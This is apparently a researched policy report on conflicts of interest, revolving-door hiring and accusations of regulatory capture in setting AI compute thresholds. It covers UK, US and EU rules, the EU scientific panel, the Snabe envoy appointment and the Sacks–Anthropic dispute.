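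It therefore approved the job on several conditions. For two years after leaving office, Sunak could not lobby the British government for Anthropic, use his contacts to help the company or start any engagement with government on its behalf. He could not advise on its bids or contracts with the government. He could advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and had to avoid subjects where his role in making policy would create a conflict. Another condition, with no time limit, barred him from using privileged information.

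The restriction on subjects is the most relevant to thresholds. A similar condition could stop a former British minister who had set a threshold from advising a lab on it, even in private. Section 207 generally lets former US officials give private advice of this kind.

Sunak left office in July 2024, so the two-year conditions ended in July 2026, about ten months after the letter. Enforcing them depended on his cooperation and Anthropic's. The company promised in writing to keep him away from lobbying and said it had set up internal procedures for this. Outsiders could notice a public meeting with a minister but could not know what he said inside the company.

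### What departments allow civil servants to do

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which contains the AI Security Institute, decides most cases involving its own staff. The decisions published in its *Business appointment rules advice 2025* show how much the conditions can vary.

| Former post | New job | Limits on lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Daisy McGregor, deputy director for international AI policy | External affairs at Anthropic, from March 2025 | No engagement with the UK government for three months, then limits on lobbying until a year after she left |
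| Imran Shafi, director for AI opportunities and policy | Chief strategy officer at the data-centre company Nscale | No lobbying for a year, though he could work with government where the company's work matched its policy |
| James Lowe, head of AI engineering | Technical staff at Anthropic, from December 2025 | No specific ban |

While they remained in government, all three had to avoid commercial discussions that might involve their next employer, and none could use privileged information after leaving. The department also immediately removed McGregor and Shafi from live policy discussions. Lowe left on 1 December 2025 and started at Anthropic the next day. His lighter conditions make sense if his new job was purely technical, though a technical employee can still tell a lab how officials think.

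McGregor's one-year restriction covered lobbying for policies that would benefit Anthropic "in particular". After her first three months, she could share the company's research and views with the government. A higher general threshold might help several labs, so it is unclear whether the restriction would have stopped her from arguing for one.

She could also work on every aspect of the cooperation agreement that the department and Anthropic signed in February 2025, the month she left. An American official who helped negotiate such an agreement would probably face a permanent ban on representing the company about it. The department may simply have wanted the cooperation to go well. But because it was setting limits on its own partner's new employee, it had an interest in the result that an outside body would not have had.

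### How many officials have moved

The fullest public count of officials who moved to the AI industry covers only one party. The Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises corporate influence on government, maintains the count. On 3 August 2026, its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior Biden officials who had gone on to the industry. A week later, the group put the number at over 100.

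The project defines AI companies broadly, including large cloud companies, chip makers, defence contractors, start-ups, trade groups, venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI, and consultancies with AI clients. It found people through targeted searches and judged their seniority from their titles and the scope of their work. Because Amazon counts as an AI company, the list might include Amazon employees whose jobs have nothing to do with frontier models.

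A president fills about 4,000 political posts, and 98 people would be about 2.5% of that number. The true share is lower because posts change hands during a term and the project also counts some officials who were not political appointees. The project acknowledges that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed out some who wanted to stay. Its figure is good evidence that the industry wants people with government experience, but it does not show how many of the 98 had worked on an AI threshold or now lobby on one.

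The Revolving Door Project reports that Anthropic has hired Joel Meyer, who set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force, and three former National Security Council staff members, including Tarun Chhabra. Meyer now runs the company's work with civilian federal agencies. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

Labs have also recruited people who served under Trump:

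- Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* set the appointment against the company's public dispute with David Sacks over AI regulation.
- James Baker, who ran the Pentagon's long-term strategy office until the administration closed it in March 2025, has also gone to Anthropic. In Defense One's *James Baker* (2026) he said he had come to study how AI might threaten existing institutions.
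- Dean Ball, who helped shape the second administration's early AI policy, left for OpenAI. He was to lead a team working on its frontier AI policy and internal governance, as reported in Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).
- Paul Christiano, CAISI's former head of AI safety, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. The Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) noted criticism that AI companies were recruiting officials in order to influence regulation.

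These jobs pose different risks. Liddell left the White House in January 2021, so any time-limited contact ban had expired years before he joined the board. Ball works on the kind of policy that includes AI thresholds, and his knowledge of the administration is recent. Christiano could never represent OpenAI to the government on a test of its models that he had worked on personally and substantially at CAISI, but he could still advise the foundation in private and criticise a general threshold. Some hires have little to do with regulation. Labs have recruited from US intelligence agencies to protect themselves against foreign spies, according to Constantin (*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026).

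### Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who helped shape the state's thinking about thresholds, has also joined a lab. He co-led the expert group that Governor Newsom asked for advice after vetoing SB 1047. The group published its final report in June 2025, and SB 53 drew on it.

The report compared four kinds of threshold, based on the developer, the cost of making the model, what the model can do, and its effects once people use it, but did not recommend a number. It found thresholds based on general facts about a developer, such as its size, mostly undesirable. It found computation the most attractive measure of cost but favored combining it with other measures in most cases. Thresholds based on risk tests and real-world effects were judged promising but hard to apply. The report also urged the state to keep thresholds adaptable.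 SB 53 reflects only part of this advice, since it combines computation with the developer's revenue and does not test what the model can do.

Cuéllar became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in January 2026, about seven months after the report came out. In August he took the new post of chief global affairs officer, overseeing the company's policy work and government relations worldwide, according to Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026). He had become director of a Stanford research centre only the month before. The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* also reports that he left the trust to take the job.

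Nothing public suggests that he expected either position when he worked on the report. It was a group report, and its conclusions did not obviously favour Anthropic over its competitors. A more modest concern is that the company gained a government-relations chief who understands the reasoning behind California's law and knows the people who may revise it. California has a one-year contact ban and a permanent ban for state officials. The permanent ban applies to proceedings with specific parties, so it probably would not cover an outside expert's general report. The one-year ban is shorter than the 14 months between the report and his executive job.

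### Do job prospects change what officials do?

An official who hopes to join a lab might act differently long before she leaves, and section 207 does not restrict her conduct in office. Nobody has measured this effect among advisers on AI thresholds, but economists have studied it in other agencies.

The clearest evidence of favouritism comes from patents. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, compared how US patent examiners treated firms that later hired them with how they treated other firms. The comparison is fairly convincing because the Patent Office assigns applications within each technical group largely without regard to who filed them. Examiners granted roughly 13% to 18% more patents to their future employers. They were also lenient to other firms that might have hired them, particularly when those firms were recruiting.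 Later patents cited the patents from lenient examiners less often, which suggests lower quality.

Securities lawyers seem to have behaved differently. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission across 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. They measured enforcement by how much of investors' losses the lawyers recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the lawyers named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend such cases had generally enforced the law more aggressively. A tough record may have shown those firms how skilled the lawyers were. However, the researchers found some signs of softer enforcement among lawyers based in Washington.

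The difference may come from what the next employer can see and what it wants in a hire. A company applying for a patent benefits directly from a lenient examiner, while a law firm wants someone who can win cases. A CAISI scientist could face either incentive. Finding a serious flaw in a lab's model might get her hired by its safety team, but a reputation for recommending costly thresholds might not appeal to its policy team.

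Research on bank regulators suggests another possible incentive. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) traced careers through a large set of public CVs and found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, more should have left when it was weak. The researchers thought the pattern fitted a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which complicated or strict rules make people who understand them more valuable. An adviser with that incentive might prefer a threshold with intricate rules for counting computation, since labs would then need help to apply it. This would be hard to detect because some of the complexity is necessary. The study measured staff movements, not individual decisions, so it cannot rule out favours by particular regulators.

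Former government staff can earn money from their contacts as well as their expertise. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the revenue the lobbyists brought in fell by 24% on average. They still knew as much about policy as before, so clients must have been paying partly for access. The drop was larger when the senator had been more powerful.

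This last result supports bans on contacting former colleagues, since they delay the sale of contacts that clients clearly value. It is less relevant to technical experts, whose knowledge may be worth more than their contacts. A one-year ban also matters less if their expertise stays useful for longer, though AI changes so quickly that knowledge of a particular threshold test may soon be out of date.

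The patent study is the closest match for decisions about whether a named model is covered, because those decisions directly help or harm an identifiable company that may also be recruiting. The study is a weaker guide to choosing a general threshold, where an adviser makes a single recommendation that others can dispute, and there is no large set of similar recommendations to check for bias. The pay difference may be larger in AI than in any of the occupations studied, which could strengthen the temptation, but these studies don't show by how much.

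The same evidence counts against a blanket ban on joining labs. Such a ban might reduce favours to future employers, but it would also discourage people from entering government if they want a well-paid career afterwards. The securities study suggests that some of them would have been especially vigorous enforcers. A narrower restriction would focus on officials who make decisions about specific companies and on former officials who lobby about a threshold they helped to write. Section 207 already covers the first group reasonably well, but it restricts the second mostly through a one-year ban that doesn't apply to many technical advisers.

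## What the European Union requires of independent experts

Members of the EU's scientific panel, which advises the Commission on which AI models pose systemic risk, may not work for an AI company while they serve. The European test depends mostly on whom the expert works for, whereas Section 208 depends on whether a particular decision would affect an official's finances. This makes the European test easier to apply but leaves gaps, because members generally have to declare shares and funding ties but not give them up.

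### How the law defines independence

Article 68 of the AI Act requires panel members to have expertise, to be independent of "any provider" of AI systems or general-purpose models, and to work carefully and objectively. A provider is anyone, from a ten-person start-up to a frontier lab, who develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market or into service under their own name.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars an expert, during her two-year term, from being an employee of a provider or having a contractual relationship with one "which could affect" her independence, impartiality and objectivity. A ban on every contract would leave hardly anyone to appoint, because almost everyone who pays for a chatbot has a contract with its developer, and most former lab employees still owe their old employer confidentiality. The regulation does not explain which contracts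 are serious enough to count.

The rules also set no cooling-off period. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) applied the ban from the date of application, so a researcher could leave a lab one day and apply the next. She could return to the lab the day after her term ended, although EU law would still forbid her to reveal confidential information.

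Applicants must declare any interest that might compromise their independence or reasonably be seen to do so, including relevant circumstances of close family members. They update the declaration before appointment and whenever something changes. The panel's secretariat publishes it with their CV, whereas most American special government employees file confidentially. The EU rules set no monetary limits like the American ones, so no holding is automatically exempt or disqualifying because of its size.

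The secretariat, which the AI Office runs with the Commission's research centre, must identify and manage conflicts of interest. When the Commission assigns a task, it considers possible conflicts and can choose a different expert. The regulation does not specify when a member must sit out a vote, but the panel's rules of procedure could.

The AI Office may, but need not, dismiss a member who takes a job with a provider or hides an interest. If it does, the Commission can appoint a replacement from a reserve list. A member who declares a large shareholding has met the duty to declare it, so the Commission would have to decide whether the holding made her unfit for the panel or only for certain tasks.

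These rules protect the panel from companies better than from the Commission, which chooses the members, assigns their tasks, pays them for work the AI Office requests and can remove them. Members do have the important freedom to start work on a qualified alert without asking the Commission first.

### From an alert to a designation

The panel can advise on how to measure computation and classify models, but it does not vote on the 10^25 threshold. The European Commission listed "compute measurements and thresholds" among the expertise it wanted from applicants. The panel most directly influences a particular company through qualified alerts.

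Suppose a lab trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, but the model performs as well as models above it. The panel may send an alert if it suspects that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete risk at EU level. At least 31 of the 60 members must agree. The alert must identify a contact at the company and set out the facts and reasons.

The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to process it. It can close the alert or start measures such as demanding information from the developer or evaluating the model. The Commission may also designate the model as a systemic risk, using criteria that include its size, abilities and number of business users. The developer would then have the same duties as if the model were above the threshold, but could ask the Commission to reconsider after six months.

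One member with a conflict of interest could rarely decide such a vote. She could have much more influence as a rapporteur, who leads a task, usually with two contributors. The three of them may write the analysis the other 57 rely on. If the panel needs a company's confidential documents, the rapporteur can request them with the support of 20 members, and only the rapporteur and contributors may see what the AI Office obtains. Keeping a conflicted member out of these roles therefore matters more than keeping her out of the final vote.

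### Who the Commission appointed

Applications closed in September 2025, and the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointments on 1 June 2026. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of those countries. These quotas spread the seats across Europe but shrink the pool of eligible people with frontier experience, many of whom are American or British. Of the 60 members, 49 are nationals of these European countries and 11 are from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum.

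The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Other members include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of AI models, on how well humans can monitor models, and on AI that improves itself.

According to the Commission, most members work in academia and the rest in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The Commission publishes their declarations of interests in a single file with their biographies. The Commission's summary covers only where members work now, so readers have to check each declaration for shares, grants or earlier jobs. Members write the declarations themselves, and the regulation does not require the Commission to publish how it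 assessed them or which tasks it kept a member away from.

Some members used to work at frontier labs, including Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI and Karl Tuyls at Google DeepMind. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models for several labs. None of this breaks the independence rule, which concerns members' current jobs and contracts.

### Four applicants

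The Commission has not published rulings on cases like the following four, so the answers depend on the wording of the regulation.

**An academic whose doctoral student has funding from a lab** probably qualifies. The university employs her, and the lab's contract is normally with the university too. If she signed the agreement herself, the Commission would have to decide whether it could affect her independence. She should declare the funding either way, because an outsider could reasonably suspect that she would not want to lose it. The obvious remedy is to keep her off tasks that involve that lab.

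**A former lab employee with unvested shares** probably does not qualify. If the lab let her keep them when she left, she still has a contract under which it will give her something valuable. She could give up the award and apply. The rule less clearly excludes someone with fully vested shares, even though they may be worth far more, because owning shares outright is not a job and need not involve a contract with the company. The Commission could still reject that person for lack of impartiality, but it would be using its discretion rather than applying a clear ban.

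A researcher at an institute funded by a safety philanthropy passes the main test, even if the donor campaigns for a lower threshold, because a philanthropy that does not supply AI is not a provider. The duty to declare is broad enough to cover the funding if people could reasonably think it affects her judgement, but the regulation does not mention an employer's donors, so two honest applicants in the same position might fill in the form differently.

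The consultant to small AI companies is likely to have the most trouble, even if none of her clients will ever train a model near 10^25 operations. Each client that sells an AI system is a provider, and she has a contract with it. The Commission has a reason to be strict about these contracts, because the panel also helps national authorities police ordinary AI systems. She could still argue that advising a maker of scheduling software would not affect her views on frontier models. She would not have this problem if her clients only used other companies' AI systems.

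These results are hard to defend for work on thresholds, because the consultant may have no stake in the threshold, while the researcher's salary may come from a donor that is trying to change it. The test makes more sense for the panel's work as a whole, which includes judging individual companies' products.

### Advisers outside the panel

The strict test applies to only some of the people who advise the Commission on AI.

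| Adviser | Role | Main rule on outside interests |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Advises on models, risks and classification | No job with a provider, and no contract with one that could affect independence |
| Advisory Forum | Gives broader advice on the AI Act | Companies may be members |
| Chairs of the code of practice | Drafted a code for developers of general-purpose models | No interest that could affect independence |
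| Outside contractors | Provide studies, tests and administrative support | No professional interest that conflicts with the contract |
| Special advisers | Advise individual Commissioners | No conflict between the adviser's duties and outside activities |

The Advisory Forum is the nearest European equivalent of an American committee of representatives. Its members come from industry, civil society and academia, and nobody expects a company's delegate to be neutral. Contractors who evaluate a model for the Commission under Article 92 of the AI Act must meet the panel's stricter standard of independence, but a consultancy that organises meetings or summarises comments does not have to.

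The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. It affects how burdensome it is for a developer to cross the threshold, though it does not set the threshold itself. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting. Four of them, Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald, are now on the scientific panel, where they can advise on enforcing duties that they helped to spell out. They may be reluctant to find fault with their own work, but this is not a conflict under the panel's rules because it involves no tie to a provider.

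In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, and its German ally LobbyControl complained that big developers had privileged access to the drafting. The chairs held separate workshops for companies that make general-purpose models, while most of the nearly 1,000 other participants had fewer chances to speak. The groups also objected that the consultancies the Commission had hired to help run the process had business ties to large technology companies.

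The Commission said it held the workshops because these companies were the code's main addressees, and it promised to share minutes with the other participants. That role is a good reason to consult the developers closely, but it doesn't explain why the other participants should have had less opportunity to answer them. The chairs' independence could not settle the complaint, since a neutral chair may still hear much more from one side.

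In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) addressed similar concerns about the organisations that write technical standards for the AI Act.

### The envoy for industrial AI

Around the time the panel started work, the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its Special Envoy for Industrial AI. Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, the German engineering company. He does not set the AI threshold and has no vote on whether a model poses systemic risk. If he recommended a new threshold, the Commission would have to adopt it through a delegated act.

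Snabe is an unpaid special adviser until 31 March 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*. He advises President Ursula von der Leyen and Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, and will write a report with recommendations. His subjects include data centres, chips, large language models and industrial uses of AI.

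Four campaign groups asked the Commission to revoke the appointment: Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl, Transparency International EU and The Good Lobby. Their letter, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), described four sets of interests:

- Siemens, which had lobbied to take AI in particular industrial sectors out of the AI Act and spends at least €3.5 million a year on lobbying the EU.
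- C3.ai, an American software company in which Snabe held shares worth more than $4 million.
- Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power to data centres. Snabe sits on its board and owns its securities.
- Temasek, a Singaporean investment company with stakes in Amazon, Nvidia, Tencent and Alibaba. He is on its board too.

The letter relied on two rules. The Commission's rules on special advisers require each Commissioner to ensure that an adviser's future duties do not conflict with any outside activities. Article 11 of the Staff Regulations, the EU's employment law for its officials, prohibits officials and special advisers from dealing with matters in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence.

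The Commission publicly told its critics that it had checked for conflicts before the appointment and found none. Snabe agreed to suspend his roles at Google Cloud and C3.ai during his term. The Commission did not regard his Siemens role as a conflict, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026) reported that the Commission had also put safeguards in place for his possible return to industry.

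A Commission spokesman argued that the job was about industrial uses of AI and innovation rather than legislation, according to Padovanews' *Hagemann Snabe's Influence on EU Policy*. The rule on special advisers compares outside activities with the adviser's duties, so narrower duties create fewer conflicts. But the Commission's announcement also gave Snabe a part in keeping innovation and the EU's "legislative framework" coherent. Even a purely industrial role would cover data centres, whose growth could benefit Bloom Energy. Suspending a board seat at C3.ai does not affect any shares held in the company.

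Other systems would have treated these interests more strictly. An American official working on a general rule may own up to $25,000 in a single company that the rule affects, and the C3.ai holding was about 160 times that. Snabe would also be very unlikely to qualify for the scientific panel while chairing Siemens, which sells AI systems. The EU therefore applies a stricter test to the panel's 60 members than to someone who advises the Commission's president directly.

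In August the Commission told members of the Parliament that it could not release documents from its conflict assessment for privacy reasons (Borak, 2026, *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser*). The campaign groups had received no reply to their letter when the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies, opened an inquiry on 10 September, according to the complainants' account in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026). At that stage the Ombudsman was asking the Commission to answer the letter (MLex, 2026, *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman*).

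Case 73718, which the European Ombudsman published on 12 November as *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), goes further because it concerns the appointment itself. It lists two issues, a possible failure to deal properly with conflicts of interest and a possible failure to be open about decision-making. These are the complainants' allegations, not findings. On 11 November, Milanović (2026) reported in the Serbian newspaper Politika that the Ombudsman was still examining whether the Commission had followed the rules.

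The Ombudsman can find maladministration and recommend a remedy but cannot cancel an appointment. An adviser's term may also end before a complaint is resolved. In an earlier complaint about a special adviser, O'Reilly (2021), then the Ombudsman, noted that the Commission had admitted shortcomings in its conflict assessment, but by then the adviser's contract had expired. Snabe's term ends less than five months after the publication of case 73718.

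### Officials who leave for industry

The Commission's permanent officials, including those who draft changes to the threshold, face stricter limits after they leave than panel members do. Article 16 of the Staff Regulations requires them to tell the Commission about any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their work in their last three years of service and could conflict with the Commission's legitimate interests, the Commission may forbid it or set conditions. If the Commission doesn't answer within 30 working days, the official can treat the job as approved.

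The Commission must also, in principle, ban senior officials from lobbying its staff for 12 months after they leave on matters they were responsible for in their last three years. A senior official who had overseen a new computation threshold could therefore not spend the next year lobbying former colleagues about it for a lab. The American bans on particular matters would not cover this case. Article 16 can also stop a former official from privately advising a lab, which American law usually allows.

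Special advisers such as Snabe have only a general duty to behave with integrity and discretion when they accept later posts. Article 16 does not apply to members of the scientific panel, who are not EU staff.

How well the limits work depends on the conditions the Commission sets. When one official moved to a law firm, the Commission barred them from working on any case they had been responsible for, or on directly related cases. It supplied a list of these cases and updated it after the official left. The European Ombudsman reviewed the approach and considered it robust. An AI Office official who joined a lab could receive a similar list of models and investigations, though the list would need to name the threshold itself to cover general policy work.

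Outsiders can find it hard to check such conditions. In another case, the Commission refused even to identify documents about a former staff member's new post, arguing that revealing whether they existed would disclose personal data. The European Ombudsman warned that the refusal could give the impression that the Commission had not followed the Staff Regulations. It also noted that, under EU case law, the public interest in a potential conflict can outweigh data protection.

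## The accusation of capture by industry

Critics who accuse AI companies of capturing the choice of a threshold rely on four premises:

1. Companies gain or lose depending on where the threshold falls.
2. People who advise on it have ties to those companies.
3. The ties change the advice.
4. The resulting rule departs from the public interest.

The first two are enough for a conflict of interest. Capture also requires the last two, which are much harder to prove. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, an early study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), similarly defines capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. By that definition, a bad rule that companies did not influence is not capture, and neither is successful lobbying for a good rule.

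### Testing the premises

The first premise is sound, but companies do not all gain from the same threshold. Suppose complying with a law costs each covered developer $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a developer with annual sales of $500 million, but less than 0.01% for Anthropic, based on the $65 billion annual rate of sales reported by Bloomberg and cited in Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Labs also take different sides. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

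The second premise is true of many advisers, but critics need to show that it is true of the people who worked on a particular threshold. Chris Fall ran CAISI without an obvious stake in any lab, while some of the officials with the largest holdings may never have advised on a threshold.

To establish the third premise, a researcher would have to know what the same adviser, or a similar one, would have recommended without the tie. The study of patent examiners came close, but it drew on thousands of comparable decisions, whereas governments choose an AI threshold once every few years. Researchers could still learn something if every member of an advisory panel wrote down a preferred number before the first meeting, because they could then compare the numbers from members with and without lab ties. They could also look for advisers whose views changed after gaining or losing a tie, or for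 messages in which a company asked an adviser for a change and got it.

Cédric O, France's former digital minister, partly fits this description. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed independently mentioned him. In office he was known as a critic of the technology industry, but after taking a stake in the French start-up Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. But lobbyists are supposed to take their company's side, so his case is weak evidence about advisers who are supposed to be neutral.

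The fourth premise needs a standard for the public interest that does not depend on who won the argument. When Wei and colleagues asked what AI regulation should achieve, their interviewees named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but some interviewees named innovation, fairness or competitiveness, and people with different goals will disagree about whether a threshold of 10^26 is too high.

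Legislators could get round this by saying in advance what a threshold is for, such as covering every model that could substantially help someone to make a biological weapon. After a year or two, testers could check how many such models the threshold had missed and how many harmless ones it had covered. If it had missed several, and officials had picked the number at the companies' request without another good reason, the case for capture would be fairly strong. Showing that companies got the number they wanted is not enough, because they may have been right. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for this point.

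### Weakening rules or burdening rivals

People use "capture" for two accusations against the AI industry. In one, companies weaken or block rules. In the other, leading labs favour strict rules because smaller rivals would struggle to comply.

The accusation about rivals usually rests on George Stigler's theory, which Dickinson (2026) applies to AI in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that a badly designed technology law gives large benefits to a few incumbents and spreads its costs thinly over everyone else, so the incumbents have the most reason to organise. Lawmakers who lack expertise then turn to those companies for guidance. Dickinson concludes that legislators should mostly leave AI to existing general law, such as the law on fraud and negligence, an approach that would also suit a company that wanted no AI threshold.

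The two accusations predict different positions on a threshold:

| Feature of the law | A company that wants weak rules | A leading lab that wants to burden rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Computation threshold | High enough to leave out its own models, or none | Low enough to cover smaller developers |
| Exemption for low revenue | Of little interest unless the company would qualify | Opposed, or set very low |
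| Duties above the threshold | Few and vague | Costly ones that the lab already meets |
| Revision over time | Raised as models grow | Fixed, so that it covers more developers each year |

The third row comes from a former congressional staffer, who told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law and force competitors to match them. The fourth follows from an argument in Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ball wrote that because the frontier moves so quickly, a threshold set there today will soon cover many more models, including some from small companies that may be unable to comply. He preferred to regulate frontier companies instead of individual models.

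An EU policy researcher told Wei and colleagues that industry had tried to raise the AI Act's computation thresholds, so that fewer models would count as advanced, and to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models. This testimony supports the accusation that companies tried to weaken the Act, but does not show that they changed the final threshold.

### Sacks and Anthropic

David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, made the best-known accusation about burdening rivals. On 14 October 2025, replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic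 agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

A week later, Anthropic's chief executive gave a fuller reply in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed to the exemption in California's SB 53 for companies with annual revenue below $500 million, though they are exempt only from the law's fuller duties. He wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption and had supported it to protect start-ups, which were among its most important customers. He added that the company would rather have one federal standard than many state laws.

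The exemption is good evidence against Sacks's charge, because a lab that wanted to burden small rivals would normally oppose it. But it is not conclusive, because the exemption covers a start-up with $50 million in revenue, which is no threat to Anthropic, but not a challenger with $600 million, which bears a much higher cost relative to its size. The exemption also protected Anthropic's reputation. Amodei said at the time that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition", according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

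Sacks's claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for the state laws is weaker. California's legislature had passed the stricter SB 1047 a year earlier, and Amodei told KQED that Anthropic had "mixed feelings" about that bill. When he made the accusation, Sacks also had stakes in hundreds of technology companies, some of which might have had to comply with such laws. Those stakes are a reason to check his claim carefully, but they do not make it false. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that companies often accuse others of capture when it suits their interests.

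In August 2026, after Sacks repeated the charge on his podcast, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors, as Kahn reported. Sacks answered that a regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval. Kahn mostly sided with Amodei. He accepted that large companies find compliance easier, but noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

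A draft federal bill linked to Anthropic leaked that October. It has a computation threshold of 10^25 operations and a revenue test of $500 million, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). The computation threshold is a tenth of California's. Sacks said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

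Whether he is right depends on how the two tests combine. If a developer must meet both, the law will not cover a start-up until its revenue reaches $500 million, however large its models are. If 10^25 operations are enough on their own, the law will cover many more companies as computing gets cheaper.

Safety advocates made nearly the opposite complaint, that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) explains that the draft would allow a model to be blocked only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A court order could last 45 days. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft included sensible policies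 that Congress should adopt. Gold's *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026) noted that a lab long seen as the champion of safety was now on the defensive.

Both complaints could be right, because they concern different thresholds in the same bill. A low threshold for coverage and a high one for intervention would require paperwork from many developers but seldom block a model. A leading lab might want that for selfish reasons, but someone with no stake could also want early information about many models and think that a court should need strong grounds to take one off the market. We cannot tell from the text alone which motive produced it, and Anthropic's record on thresholds is mixed. Its support for revenue exemptions is evidence against the accusation about rivals, while the lower computation threshold in the draft is some evidence for it.

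### What interviews and news reports can show

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with experts at European and British think tanks. One interview was with a group, so they spoke to slightly more than 17 experts. They did not approach anyone who worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models.

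They showed interviewees a list of ways in which industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most.

| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, data or computing power | 10 |
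| Information management | Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Status | Using technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Shaping press coverage | 7 |

Experts named donations and gifts as an important channel in only four interviews. They disagreed about the revolving door, and some expected it to matter more once there were rules to enforce. The most common concerns were therefore mostly about channels that conflict-of-interest law does not cover.

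Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about the companies' influence. The majority feared that rules would be too weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. Another said that AI developers had no reason to seek such barriers because they had not yet commercialised their products, though they now have.

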